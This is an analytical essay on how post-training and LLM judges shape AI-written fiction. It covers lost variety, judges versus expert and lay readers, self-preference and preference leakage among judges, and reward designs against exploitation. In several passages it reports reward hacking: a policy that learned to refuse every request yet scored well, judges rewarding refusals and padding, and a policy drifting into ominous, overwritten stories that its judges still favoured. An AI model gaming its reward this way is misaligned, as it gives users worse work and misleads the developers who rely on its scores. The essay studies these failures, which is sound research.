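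Preference optimisation may do more to make models resemble each other than to make a single model repeat itself. Qiu and colleagues found that the average distance between OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's responses fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), then only to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute made both models, so some of that convergence could come from shared methods and data.

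### How much does reinforcement learning explain?

In these open models, reinforcement learning explains very little of the loss of variety. Of the 66 points the Instruct line lost, 38 came from supervised fine-tuning, 23 from DPO, and 5 from reinforcement learning. In the Think line, reinforcement learning slightly increased variety. It made almost no difference on the fiction measures in *Narrative Flattening*.

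But that stage mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, and it didn't reward good fiction. The results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models alike, but they are weak evidence about the effects of training against a judge's preferences. That kind of training severely narrowed some of the writing models in Raychev and colleagues' and Ye and Benton's experiments. The DPO figures better indicate how learned preferences affect a finished model, and they range from 4 to 23 points depending on what came before DPO.

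Stage-by-stage comparisons can also miss the effects of reinforcement learning in another model. One of the Think line's two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been through reinforcement learning, so some of the 62 points attributed to supervised fine-tuning may have come from that earlier training. Similarly, anyone who examined only GPT-5.5's training stages would probably have attributed the goblins to supervised fine-tuning. To separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of the teacher's reinforcement learning, developers would need to train two copies of the same base model, one on texts the teacher wrote before its reinforcement learning and one on texts it wrote afterward, and compare the habits each copy picks up.

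## Are judges making mistakes, or do ordinary readers like this prose?

If judges from different companies prefer the same kind of prose, it matters whether ordinary readers like it too. One view is that judges reward defects any careful reader would reject, so training models on their scores makes stories worse for everybody. Another is that the scores match popular taste fairly well, and the complaints come from writers, editors and critics. Developers who accept the first view should fix the judge, but if they accept the second, they have to choose between writing for ordinary readers and writing for the people who complain.

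### The case that judges are mistaken

Judges sometimes reward text that is unlikely to appeal to any reader. GPT models gave high marks to Heilig's nonsense prose, and gpt-oss-120b gave top marks to responses that refused to write anything.

Ordinary people also disagree with judges about milder features. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs of answers, people chose the version with added jargon less than half as often as the reward models did. For fiction, *StoryAlign* (2026) found that current reward models poorly capture people's preferences between stories and often favour machine-written stories over human ones.

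People who hold this view can also explain why readers sometimes agree with the judge. Many readers vote hastily, and stock phrasing makes a good first impression because it is easy to read and sounds literary. If those readers slowed down, as the professionals on Hemingway-bench did, or read a second story with the same ending, they might agree with the critics.

### The case that judges report popular taste

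Readers often enjoy machine-written fiction more than human-written fiction, even when they can see its flaws. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) showed 101 people pairs of stories of about 500 words. One story in each pair was a winning entry in a flash fiction competition, and GPT-4o wrote the other from a short summary of the first one's premise. People enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67% of the ratings.

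Participants in the study also judged which story was kitschier. Philosophers of art use "kitsch" for work that aims at mass appeal through familiar forms and stock emotions, but ordinary readers use the word in several ways, so each participant first chose one of four definitions. Those who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content judged GPT-4o's story kitschier in 85% of their ratings.

Most readers didn't mind kitsch. Those who defined it as writing that is easy to take in enjoyed GPT-4o's story 80% of the time when they judged it the kitschier one, and 52% of the time when they didn't. Only readers who defined kitsch as bad art showed the opposite pattern, enjoying the story 29% of the time when they judged it kitschier and 91% of the time when they didn't. Klinge and colleagues warn against using enjoyment as the only test of artistic value, but a defender of popular taste could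 reply that most people read stories to enjoy them. The study used only ten pairs and one model, so the 67% may not hold for other stories.

Demand for AI fiction is also high. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including fan fiction, roleplay and erotica. Heavy users accounted for much of this and often asked for similar stories repeatedly. They may want repetition that would bore a critic, though they may also put up with the prose because they can't get their particular story anywhere else.

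Expert taste also changes over time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites the critic Mark McGurl on how American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" to "Find your voice". If professional standards change with fashions in writing programmes, a judge that departs from those standards hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five datasets and found evidence of two kinds of taste. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to complex sentences, varied vocabulary and readability. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to range of theme, sentence rhythm and changes of emotion. Lay readers in one dataset preferred the machine-written text 57.6% of the time, while critics in two others preferred it 13.1% and 2.2% of the time.

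However, these groups read different things. The lay readers compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers. The critics compared larger models' writing with that of the novelist Patricio Pron and with stories from *The New Yorker*. Some of the gap between 57.6% and 2.2% must come from the stronger human writers in the critics' comparisons.

### The same passages, two kinds of reader

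A fairer comparison gives both groups the same texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) did this with passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Twenty-eight writers from leading MFA (Master of Fine Arts) programmes in the United States competed against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain.

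The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. No writer judged their own work. In a second condition, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each of 30 living authors' complete works and repeated the comparison.

| Machine text | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | Share choosing the machine text | Agreement (kappa) |
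|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | MFA-trained | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted models | General | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. Each one divides the odds that readers chose the machine's passage by the odds that they chose the human one. If readers choose the machine's passage a share p of the time, those two odds are p / (1 − p) and (1 − p) / p, so

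odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 1.82 therefore means that general readers chose the models' passages about 57% of the time, not that they favoured them by nearly two to one. The experts' odds ratio of 0.13 means that they chose the models' passages about 27% of the time. Experts and general readers disagreed about the same passages, but the experts' preference was much stronger.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also count each pair once, by majority vote. Panels of three experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models, but preferred the machine's passage in 62% of pairs with fine-tuned models. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% of individual expert choices that went to human writers because majority voting leaves out the dissenting votes.

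According to the paper's abstract, its 131 lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. But with prompted models, panels of five lay judges chose the human passage in 44% of the 150 pairs, which the paper describes as no clear preference. If lay readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, a character's inner life and what particular images or sentence structures contributed. This difference fits the two kinds of taste that Marco and colleagues found.

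### What does a 57% majority mean?

The kappa values in the table measure how often readers of the same pair agreed, after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If general readers choose the machine's writing 57% of the time, two readers choosing at random at that rate will agree about 51% of the time. A kappa of 0.08 corresponds to only 55% agreement. For the experts, the same calculation gives 77% agreement, compared with 61% by chance.

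General readers may have agreed so little because each has firm preferences that differ from other people's. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour this explanation and say they expected diverse tastes. Or most readers may have found the two passages about equally good and chosen almost at random, with a slight lean towards the machine's. Showing readers the same pair again some weeks later would help separate the explanations, since people with firm preferences should mostly repeat their choice.

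The lean toward AI text comes from 2,850 judgments and is much larger than chance would produce. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. People chose to take that quiz, so they may not be typical readers, but the result is similar. These majorities don't show that readers share a standard that the AI text meets and the human text fails.

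Adding up votes can make a weak preference look like a strong one. Suppose each reader independently has a 57% chance of choosing the machine's passage.

| Readers on each panel | Share of pairs in which the machine's passage wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 19 | 73% |
| 101 | 92% |

Every reader in this example has the same weak preference, but the largest panels make the machine look like the clear winner.

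Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 57% preference corresponds to a lead of only 0.3 points. A reward model that learned this lead exactly would still score the preferred style higher on average, so training would keep pushing the policy towards it. The 43% of choices that went the other way reduce the lead, but they don't train the policy to write a second style for the people who made them. Even a judge that measures popular taste correctly can therefore produce a model that doesn't write for a large minority of readers.

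### Do general readers like the clichés?

The fine-tuned models make it harder to argue that general readers want the usual machine style. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The machine's share of general readers' votes rose from about 57% with prompting to 70% with fine-tuning. It should have fallen if those readers had liked the features that made the prompted passages detectable, since fine-tuning removed those features.

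Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram rated as more machine-like, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. General readers didn't penalize machine-like text, whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned. The simplest explanation is that they tolerate clichés and respond to other qualities, such as clarity, which the fine-tuned models may also have provided.

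This comparison has weaknesses. The fine-tuned condition covered only 30 of the 50 authors and used only GPT-4o, and nobody compared fine-tuned passages with prompted ones directly. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that for 24 of those 30 authors, the machine's share of quality votes from all readers was higher after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models learned by imitating published books, without a judge, and experts and ordinary readers both preferred their passages to those of the MFA-trained writers. This suggests that a developer training a writing model doesn't always have to choose between pleasing experts and pleasing everyone else, at least for short passages in a known author's style.

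### Judges can exaggerate a slight preference

Even if judges lean the same way as the public, they may lean much further. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 human stories from Reddit and 100 stories by newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers with no connection to universities, rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rated all 200 stories on the same scale. Neither the people nor the judge knew where a story came from. These are five of the eleven results:

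| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People found the two sets mostly indistinguishable. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail) were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge favoured the AI stories on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity.

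The averages suggest that the judge and people usually preferred the same group of stories. People also gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on ten of the eleven qualities, although most of those differences could be chance. But the judge's lead for AI stories on novelty was almost five times as large as people's, and on surprise the judge and people favored different groups. The judge's lead on creativity looks no larger than people's only because it gave the human stories 4.90, which left almost no room on the scale for a higher score.

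The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories. Its rankings for surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement), and its closest match was 0.31, for elaboration. A judge like this could teach a policy to add detail, but it would give little useful guidance on whether a twist works. The policy would learn nothing if every rollout got the same score, such as a 5.

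Two features of the study could make people look less discerning than they are. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the scores are noisy. And 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so raters who chose Italian read human plots in Gemini's wording, which would hide much of the difference in style. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one judge.

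The same model's judgments can match different audiences' preferences, depending on the question it is given. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had 26 professional writers mark phrases in short fiction passages as novel or as not making sense in context. One phrase that didn't make sense in context was GPT-5's description of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The team then had GPT-5 look for both kinds of phrase in other texts and tested whether its counts predicted which text people preferred.

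| GPT-5's count | Odds ratio with experts | Odds ratio with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Novel phrases | 1.88 | 1.24 (marginal) |
| Phrases that don't fit the context | No clear relationship | 0.77 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that texts with more of these phrases tended to win, and one below 1 means they tended to lose. The novelty count correlated with experts' preferences and, more weakly, with the crowd's, while the count of ill-fitting phrases correlated only with the crowd's.

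Experts may still mind phrases that make no sense, because GPT-5 was bad at finding the ones the writers had marked. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, it scored about 14 for ill-fitting phrases and 41 for novel ones. It may have flagged unusual wording that casual readers dislike and experts accept. The two audiences also read different material. Experts compared human imitations of famous authors with machine ones, while the crowd, voting on LMArena, compared the outputs of two models. The result is still a reason not to ask whether "the judge" has expert or popular taste, since changing the grading prompt may change the answer.

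### Released prose and over-optimised prose

The reader studies above mostly used models that companies had released, or fine-tuned versions of them. A released model has had some preference training, but its developers also chose when to stop and which version to release. Training against a judge for thousands of steps can produce very different prose, so readers' approval of a released model doesn't show whether they would like what it would write after more training.

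In one of GPT-4o's stories in the kitsch study, a father was drunk when a car killed his small daughter. Two months later, he sits in the dark with her stuffed lion and resolves to change. Many readers could find that moving once. But if a judge gave the story a high score, a policy could learn to supply a dead child, a treasured toy and a late resolution whatever the prompt asked for, and the same readers might be tired of it by the third story.

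Training a judge on popular taste doesn't prevent this. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes, and a policy later trained on that judge without safeguards ended up giving almost every story the same theme. The votes showed which posted stories readers liked, but contained no information about how readers would react to a hundred versions of one story.

A recent training run shows that a policy's style can change greatly while model judges continue to rate its stories highly. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit stories, then trained it to write stories that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would prefer to human ones. They used GPT-5.5 as a separate judge and to label the style of 200 stories. It labelled more than half of the policy's stories as ominous in tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. It also classed 30% of the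 policy's stories as overwritten, compared with almost none from the other training methods.

GPT-5.5 nevertheless gave this policy the highest win rate of any method in the study, a little above 22% against human stories. It could identify the overwriting when asked about style, but still preferred the policy when asked which story was better. Damani and colleagues had no human readers rate the stories, so it is unknown whether the public would also have rated the ominous ones highest.

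The closest evidence from human readers is mixed. Readers preferred the final POLARIS and LongWriter-Zero models to the models they were compared with, so training against a judge can produce writing that people like. But both projects penalised some kinds of repetition, and readers saw a version that the researchers had chosen to present. In Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the trained model's replies never won a comparison with a real line, but a reply can fail because it is a poor prediction of everyday conversation, and a story can't fail that way.

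No published study seems to have shown lay readers the stories a fiction-writing model produces late in training, when its training score is still rising but a reference judge's score has begun to fall. Until one does, the popularity of released models is weak evidence that people would like the stories that the models' training judges reward most.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

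The experiment would start with a judge trained on lay readers' choices between stories, since this is the setup most favorable to the popular-taste view. Researchers would train a policy against this judge for much longer than usual and keep three versions: the model before training, the version with the highest score from a reference judge, and a late version with a higher score from the training judge but a lower one from the reference judge. All three would write stories for the same new prompts, within the same range of lengths so that padding didn't decide the result.

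Lay and expert readers would then compare complete stories without knowing their source. The important comparison is between the middle and late versions. Experts would probably dislike the late version on either view, so only the lay readers' choices could settle the question.

Some readers should compare a single pair of stories. Others should read ten stories from each version over several days, so that they encounter any repetition, and then choose which version they want to read another story from.

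| Lay readers' choice from one pair | Their choice after ten stories from each | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late version | Late version | The judge reports popular taste, even after long training |
| Middle version | Middle version | The judge is mistaken about what these readers like |
| Late version | Middle version | Readers like the habits but not their repetition |
| No preference | Middle version | The stories are about equally good alone, but the late ones are too alike |

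Researchers should also show some pairs to the same readers again a few weeks later. If lay readers split evenly but repeat their own choices, their tastes are stable but different, and a single policy can't satisfy them all. If they don't repeat their choices, the judge is being trained on very weak preferences.

The single-pair test wouldn't cost much. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference reliably takes about 780 independent choices. Reading two 1,000-word stories takes about eight minutes, so at the $15 an hour that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their general readers, the test would cost around $1,600. A real study would need more choices, because several readers would judge the same stories, and the ten-story test would cost several times as much per reader.

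## What goes wrong when one model family both trains and ranks writers?

Large human comparisons are rare, so most writing models get their public ranking from another model. If that model and the training judge belong to the same family (one company's line of related models), both may make the same mistakes. A writing model that exploits such a mistake can get higher rewards during training and then a better ranking, even if readers find its stories no better.

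### Where this happens

The policy that learned to refuse every request is a clear example. It was trained with a judge that had learned to imitate one OpenAI model, and it scored very well on a benchmark judged by another.

According to Moonshot AI's technical report, Kimi K2 acted as its own critic, ranking its responses in pairs against written criteria. Moonshot also kept updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Those results should help the critic detect errors in arithmetic, but they aren't direct evidence of whether it overrates metaphors in creative writing.

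This kind of training goes wrong when the critic overrates some responses more than others. A critic that overrates all of its own model's text equally would do little harm. If it adds half a point to everything Kimi K2 writes, every response in the group gets the same half point, which cancels out when the training program compares the responses with one another. The half point does matter on a public leaderboard, where the model competes with other companies' models.

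EQ-Bench Creative Writing is one such leaderboard. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, and the ranking combines rubric scores with direct comparisons. In May 2026, Surge AI still described the grader as based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7. A year earlier, EQ-Bench named Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for its separate ranking of emotional intelligence. The operators can change the judge at any time, so scores should always be reported with the judge's name and version.

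In 2024, EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* included a test of how well models judge creative writing, with columns for "Self Bias" and "Family Bias". But the operators write on the site's About page, quoted in Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, that they "do not control for the judge possibly preferring its own outputs".

It isn't clear that Claude models benefit. Surge AI complains that weaker models have ranked above Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which isn't what a strong preference for Claude would produce.

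### Self-preference as a number

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text by itself or by models of its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports both forms, with some judges giving systematically higher ratings to their relatives' outputs as well as their own. One way to measure it is

self-preference = win rate from the same-family judge − average win rate from the other judges

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to write feedback on people's stories. They then had larger models from the same families choose the more constructive of two pieces of feedback, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how far each judge's win rate for a family was from the average of the other two judges' win rates for that family, in percentage points.

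| Judge | Gemma's feedback | Llama's feedback | Qwen's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
| Qwen | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

Self-preference, shown on the diagonal, was +3.80 for Gemma, +2.63 for Llama and −2.78 for Qwen. The Qwen judge rated its own family lower than the other judges did.

Suppose Gemma's feedback won 55.0% of comparisons with the Gemma judge, 49.7% with the Llama judge and 52.7% with the Qwen judge. The Llama and Qwen judges average 51.2%, so Gemma's self-preference is 3.8 points. These win rates are invented, but they reproduce the whole first column. The result depends on the comparison judges, since Gemma's self-preference would be 2.3 points with only the Qwen judge and 5.3 points with only the Llama judge.

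Stahl and colleagues consider these biases small and report no margin of error for them. An advantage of 3.8 percentage points could still change the order of close competitors. It would turn an even match into a 53.8% win rate, a lead of about 26 Elo points. The judges compared feedback, so the figures may be different for stories.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own text

A judge may choose its own text because that text is better. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three models from other families. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered the same 500 general requests.

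| Judge | Share of comparisons won by Qwen's answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.0% |
| Panel | 54.5% |

With Llama as the standard, Qwen seems to overrate its own answers by 2.3 points, but with the panel as the standard, it underrates them by 2.2 points. The panel is an imperfect standard too, since it agreed with human judges on 74 of the 100 pairs of answers that Chen and colleagues had them compare.

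*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to individual choices between news summaries. A judge's preference for its own summary counts as legitimate if most judges from other families share it, and illegitimate if most of them prefer the other summary.

Weak judges can seem biased when they are only guessing. If a panel prefers a small model's answers 5% of the time and that model judges by picking at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time, 45 points more than the panel, without favouring itself. This may explain part of the 41.7-point gap that Chen and colleagues found for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 2.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reanalyses earlier findings with a baseline for evaluator quality, and only 51% of the examples remain statistically significant.

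Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead used pairs of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 general requests and counted two answers as equal if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on average, scored them within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged pairs in both orders. They measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a preselected answer both times when neither answer was its own.

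| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the preselected answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The differences come from unrounded rates. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model related to Kimi K2, rarely chose the same answer after the two answers swapped places, even when neither was its own, so its verdicts probably depended heavily on the order.

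Claude's result is another reason not to assume that EQ-Bench's grader favours Claude, though the result comes from a later Claude model and a different task. The method also relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equally good. If both overrate the same kind of answer, some of the pairs they judge equal will differ in quality.

Asking judges narrower questions doesn't necessarily eliminate self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that it persists when judges mark rubric criteria one at a time, even criteria that a program could check.

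### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another company if that model was trained on text written by a model related to the judge. This is called preference leakage, a term from *Preference Leakage* (2025), which found a clear bias of this kind in its experiments. The bias was stronger when the trained model was smaller, and it varied with the type of question. It was hard to detect, especially when the questions or the judging criteria were subjective, as they are in fiction.

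Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Qwen model on 10,000 stories by Claude and enters it on a leaderboard with a Claude judge. The leaderboard lists the model under Qwen, so a rule against Claude judging Claude models wouldn't apply. Even an open project can have ties to a judge. OLMo 3's preference data includes GPT verdicts, so a GPT judge isn't fully independent of OLMo 3.

Style may explain part of this preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the self-preference of one small Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. A student model that imitates its teacher's texts will pick up some of the teacher's style, which a related judge may reward. Rewriting is a reasonable precaution when a judge compares factual answers, but in fiction, style is part of what the judge is supposed to assess.

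### Does training give the writer and the judge the same taste?

The simplest circularity worry is that the judge will favor predictable writing. Post-training makes a model's stories more predictable. If it also taught the model to prefer predictable stories as a judge, each new writer would be rewarded for the same narrowness. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using models with about 7 billion parameters from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr.

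They had the model from each training stage write 20 stories for each of ten prompts, which produced 1,389 usable stories. To measure predictability, they gave each story to another model and calculated its average surprise per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to each token. Every model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers fitted this formula to the verdicts:

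P(judge picks story X) = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is equal. If training had made the judges share the writers' taste, b would have become more negative with each stage.

| Model | Change in its stories' surprise | b when asked which story is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | – | −0.057 |
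| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2, DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr, base | – | +0.024 |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | −24.9% | +0.023 |
| Zephyr, DPO (final) | −24.0% | +0.076 |

The second column uses the other family's base model as the reader. Both families' stories became more predictable, but the judges' preferences barely moved in that direction. The pairs of stories that OLMo-2 judged differed in surprise by 0.40 on average, so the change in b from −0.057 to −0.069 made its final judge only about half a percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable story. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

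Training also changed how story length and order affected the judges' verdicts. When asked which story was "more creative", judges from both families favoured longer stories more than before. When asked which was "better", Zephyr's preference for longer stories grew, but OLMo-2 moved further towards shorter ones. Order also mattered more on the "more creative" question, where the average gap between a judge's verdicts in the two orders rose from 15 to 37 points for OLMo-2 and from 15 to 21 for Zephyr.

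Most trained judges failed a basic check when asked which of two texts was more creative. Each pair contained an intact story and the same words in random order. Both base models usually chose the intact story, but Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and most of the other trained judges tended to pick whichever text came first. When asked which text was better, every judge chose the intact story at least 88% of the time.

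Nik Khah and Bahreini think the Zephyr judge rated text as creative because it was unusual, whether or not it made sense. A larger judge might not make this mistake, but a developer whose rubric includes creativity could easily check, since the test takes only 60 pairs.

These results weaken the worry, at least for small models, that as a writer becomes more predictable, judges from its family will come to prefer predictable stories. But other traits can cause the same problem. If a writer learns to pad its stories and a related judge favours length, the judge will still score the padding as an improvement. A family can also have a preference before post-training, as OLMo-2's base model slightly preferred predictable stories.

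The study didn't test self-preference, because no judge read stories by its own model family. Each pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so a preference for later models' stories would be hard to distinguish from a preference for predictable ones.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix the second problem by using one model to write pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story had no clear effect. Raising the sampling temperature made the stories less predictable, but at least one no longer made sense. The researchers compared eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable one in six, so a judge that prefers predictable stories might be right.

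### Judges from other families

One remedy is to correct the judge. Barzdukas and colleagues adjusted a Llama judge's internal activations, which reversed up to 97% of its illegitimate choices. But the three adjustments that worked this well also reversed between 47% and 93% of its legitimate ones. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges compare answers on five separate qualities and take a majority vote, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

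It is simpler to use a judge from another family, or a panel that leaves out the family of the model it is scoring. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested the second approach with a panel of models from several companies. Leaving out each model's own family changed no rankings, and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. That suggests self-preference had little effect on those rankings. However, each ranking had only three models, and the tasks covered science questions and specialist subjects such as law, not fiction.

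A mixed panel works well when its judges make different mistakes. In another of Apartsin and Aperstein's tests, one judge's scores tended to fall with length (a correlation of −0.18) and another's tended to rise (+0.23). For the panel's average score, the correlation was only 0.01. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make:

panel's error = shared error + average of the judges' individual errors

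Suppose an ornate story deserves a 6, but every judge adds about a point for ornate language. The judge from the writer's own family gives it 7.6, and three others give it 6.7, 7.1 and 7.2. Leaving out the first judge lowers the average from 7.15 to 7.0, which is still a point too high.

The prompted judges that preferred flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests came from three companies, and dropping any one of them wouldn't bring the panel close to people's preferences. Shared training data can give different companies' judges the same bias, just as it can give their writing models the same verbal habits.

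Agreement between judges can make a shared error harder to notice. Apartsin and Aperstein also tried giving more weight to judges that agreed with the rest of the panel. The panel stayed about as accurate when they added six judges that scored at random to four competent ones. But when they added five judges that all made the same error, those five outvoted the four competent judges and reversed the ranking. If most companies' judges overrate ornate prose, this method would give less weight to the one judge that doesn't.

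### Human panels

People can catch errors that every family of judges makes. In the story-feedback study, five people with experience in writing or editing rated 600 pieces of feedback. Their ratings of how constructive the feedback was correlated at 0.34 to 0.36 with the individual model judges' verdicts, and at 0.38 with the majority vote of all three. Combining families therefore brought the verdicts only slightly closer to the human ratings.

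If people can read only a few of the stories, the developer should include some on which the model judges agree. Disagreement shows that at least one judge is wrong, but comparing the judges' scores can't reveal an error they all share.

Human panels have limits too. A panel of lay readers can't show what experts would think, and some paid readers may have a language model do the work, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of their crowdworkers. If many readers on a panel did this, the panel would amount to another model judge.

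## Which reward designs reduce exploitation?

Human panels are too slow to score every rollout, so developers also look for rewards that are harder to exploit. The earliest attempts corrected the reward model. Newer designs for creative writing change how the training program turns a judge's verdict into a reward, or what it compares each story with. Developers set all of these designs before training starts, so they work best against exploits the developers expected.

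### Early fixes: length correction and ensembles

*ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, targets padding. Its reward model gives each response two scores, one for quality and one for length, and learns to predict people's choices from their sum. A second training objective makes the length score correlate with the number of tokens and keeps the quality score from correlating with it. Policy training then discards the length score and uses only the quality score.

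On answers to general questions, the correlation between the quality score and length was about −0.03, and the reward model's accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected model still favoured longer answers. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, while the published accuracy figures imply that the ordinary reward model chose it in about 78% and the corrected one in about 73%. The correlation pools answers to many prompts, so it can be near zero even if the model usually favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

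Later attempts to remove length bias by changing the training data also had limited success. Balancing LitBench's pairs for length didn't stop Baldo and colleagues' policy from padding its stories, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples reduced disagreement with people over length by only 3.4 points. Length is also the easiest feature to separate, because a program can count it.

Another early idea was to average several reward models, in the hope that text that fools one won't fool the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on summaries and assistant answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on familiar text, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 candidates more than half the time. In evaluations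 made entirely by other models, ensembles of five produced better policies than single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds.

Like mixed panels of judges, the ensembles couldn't correct errors that all their members made. Policies still wrote overlong summaries and overused formulaic answer formats. One version subtracted the spread of the members' scores from their average, which lowered the reward for texts they disagreed on. This can make a shared error worse. Suppose three reward models give an unusual but good story 9, 6 and 6, and all give a padded story 8. The padded story's average is one point higher. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the good story's score to 5.6 and leaves the padded story's at 8, so the gap grows to 2.4 points.

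*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the rewards in an ensemble share a bias, adding more of them moves the trained policy toward the one that is optimal for their biased average.

### Rewarding a win over another story

Jia and colleagues' judge writes principles and a critique before it scores a pair of texts, a design aimed at self-justification and padding. For example, if the judge writes that a farewell card should be brief, that principle gives it a basis for marking down a card that comes with five notes explaining its merits.

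The team first taught the judge this format using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's critiques of 500 pairs of texts. In each pair, Claude had agreed with the human label whichever text came first. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for giving the higher score to the text people had preferred.

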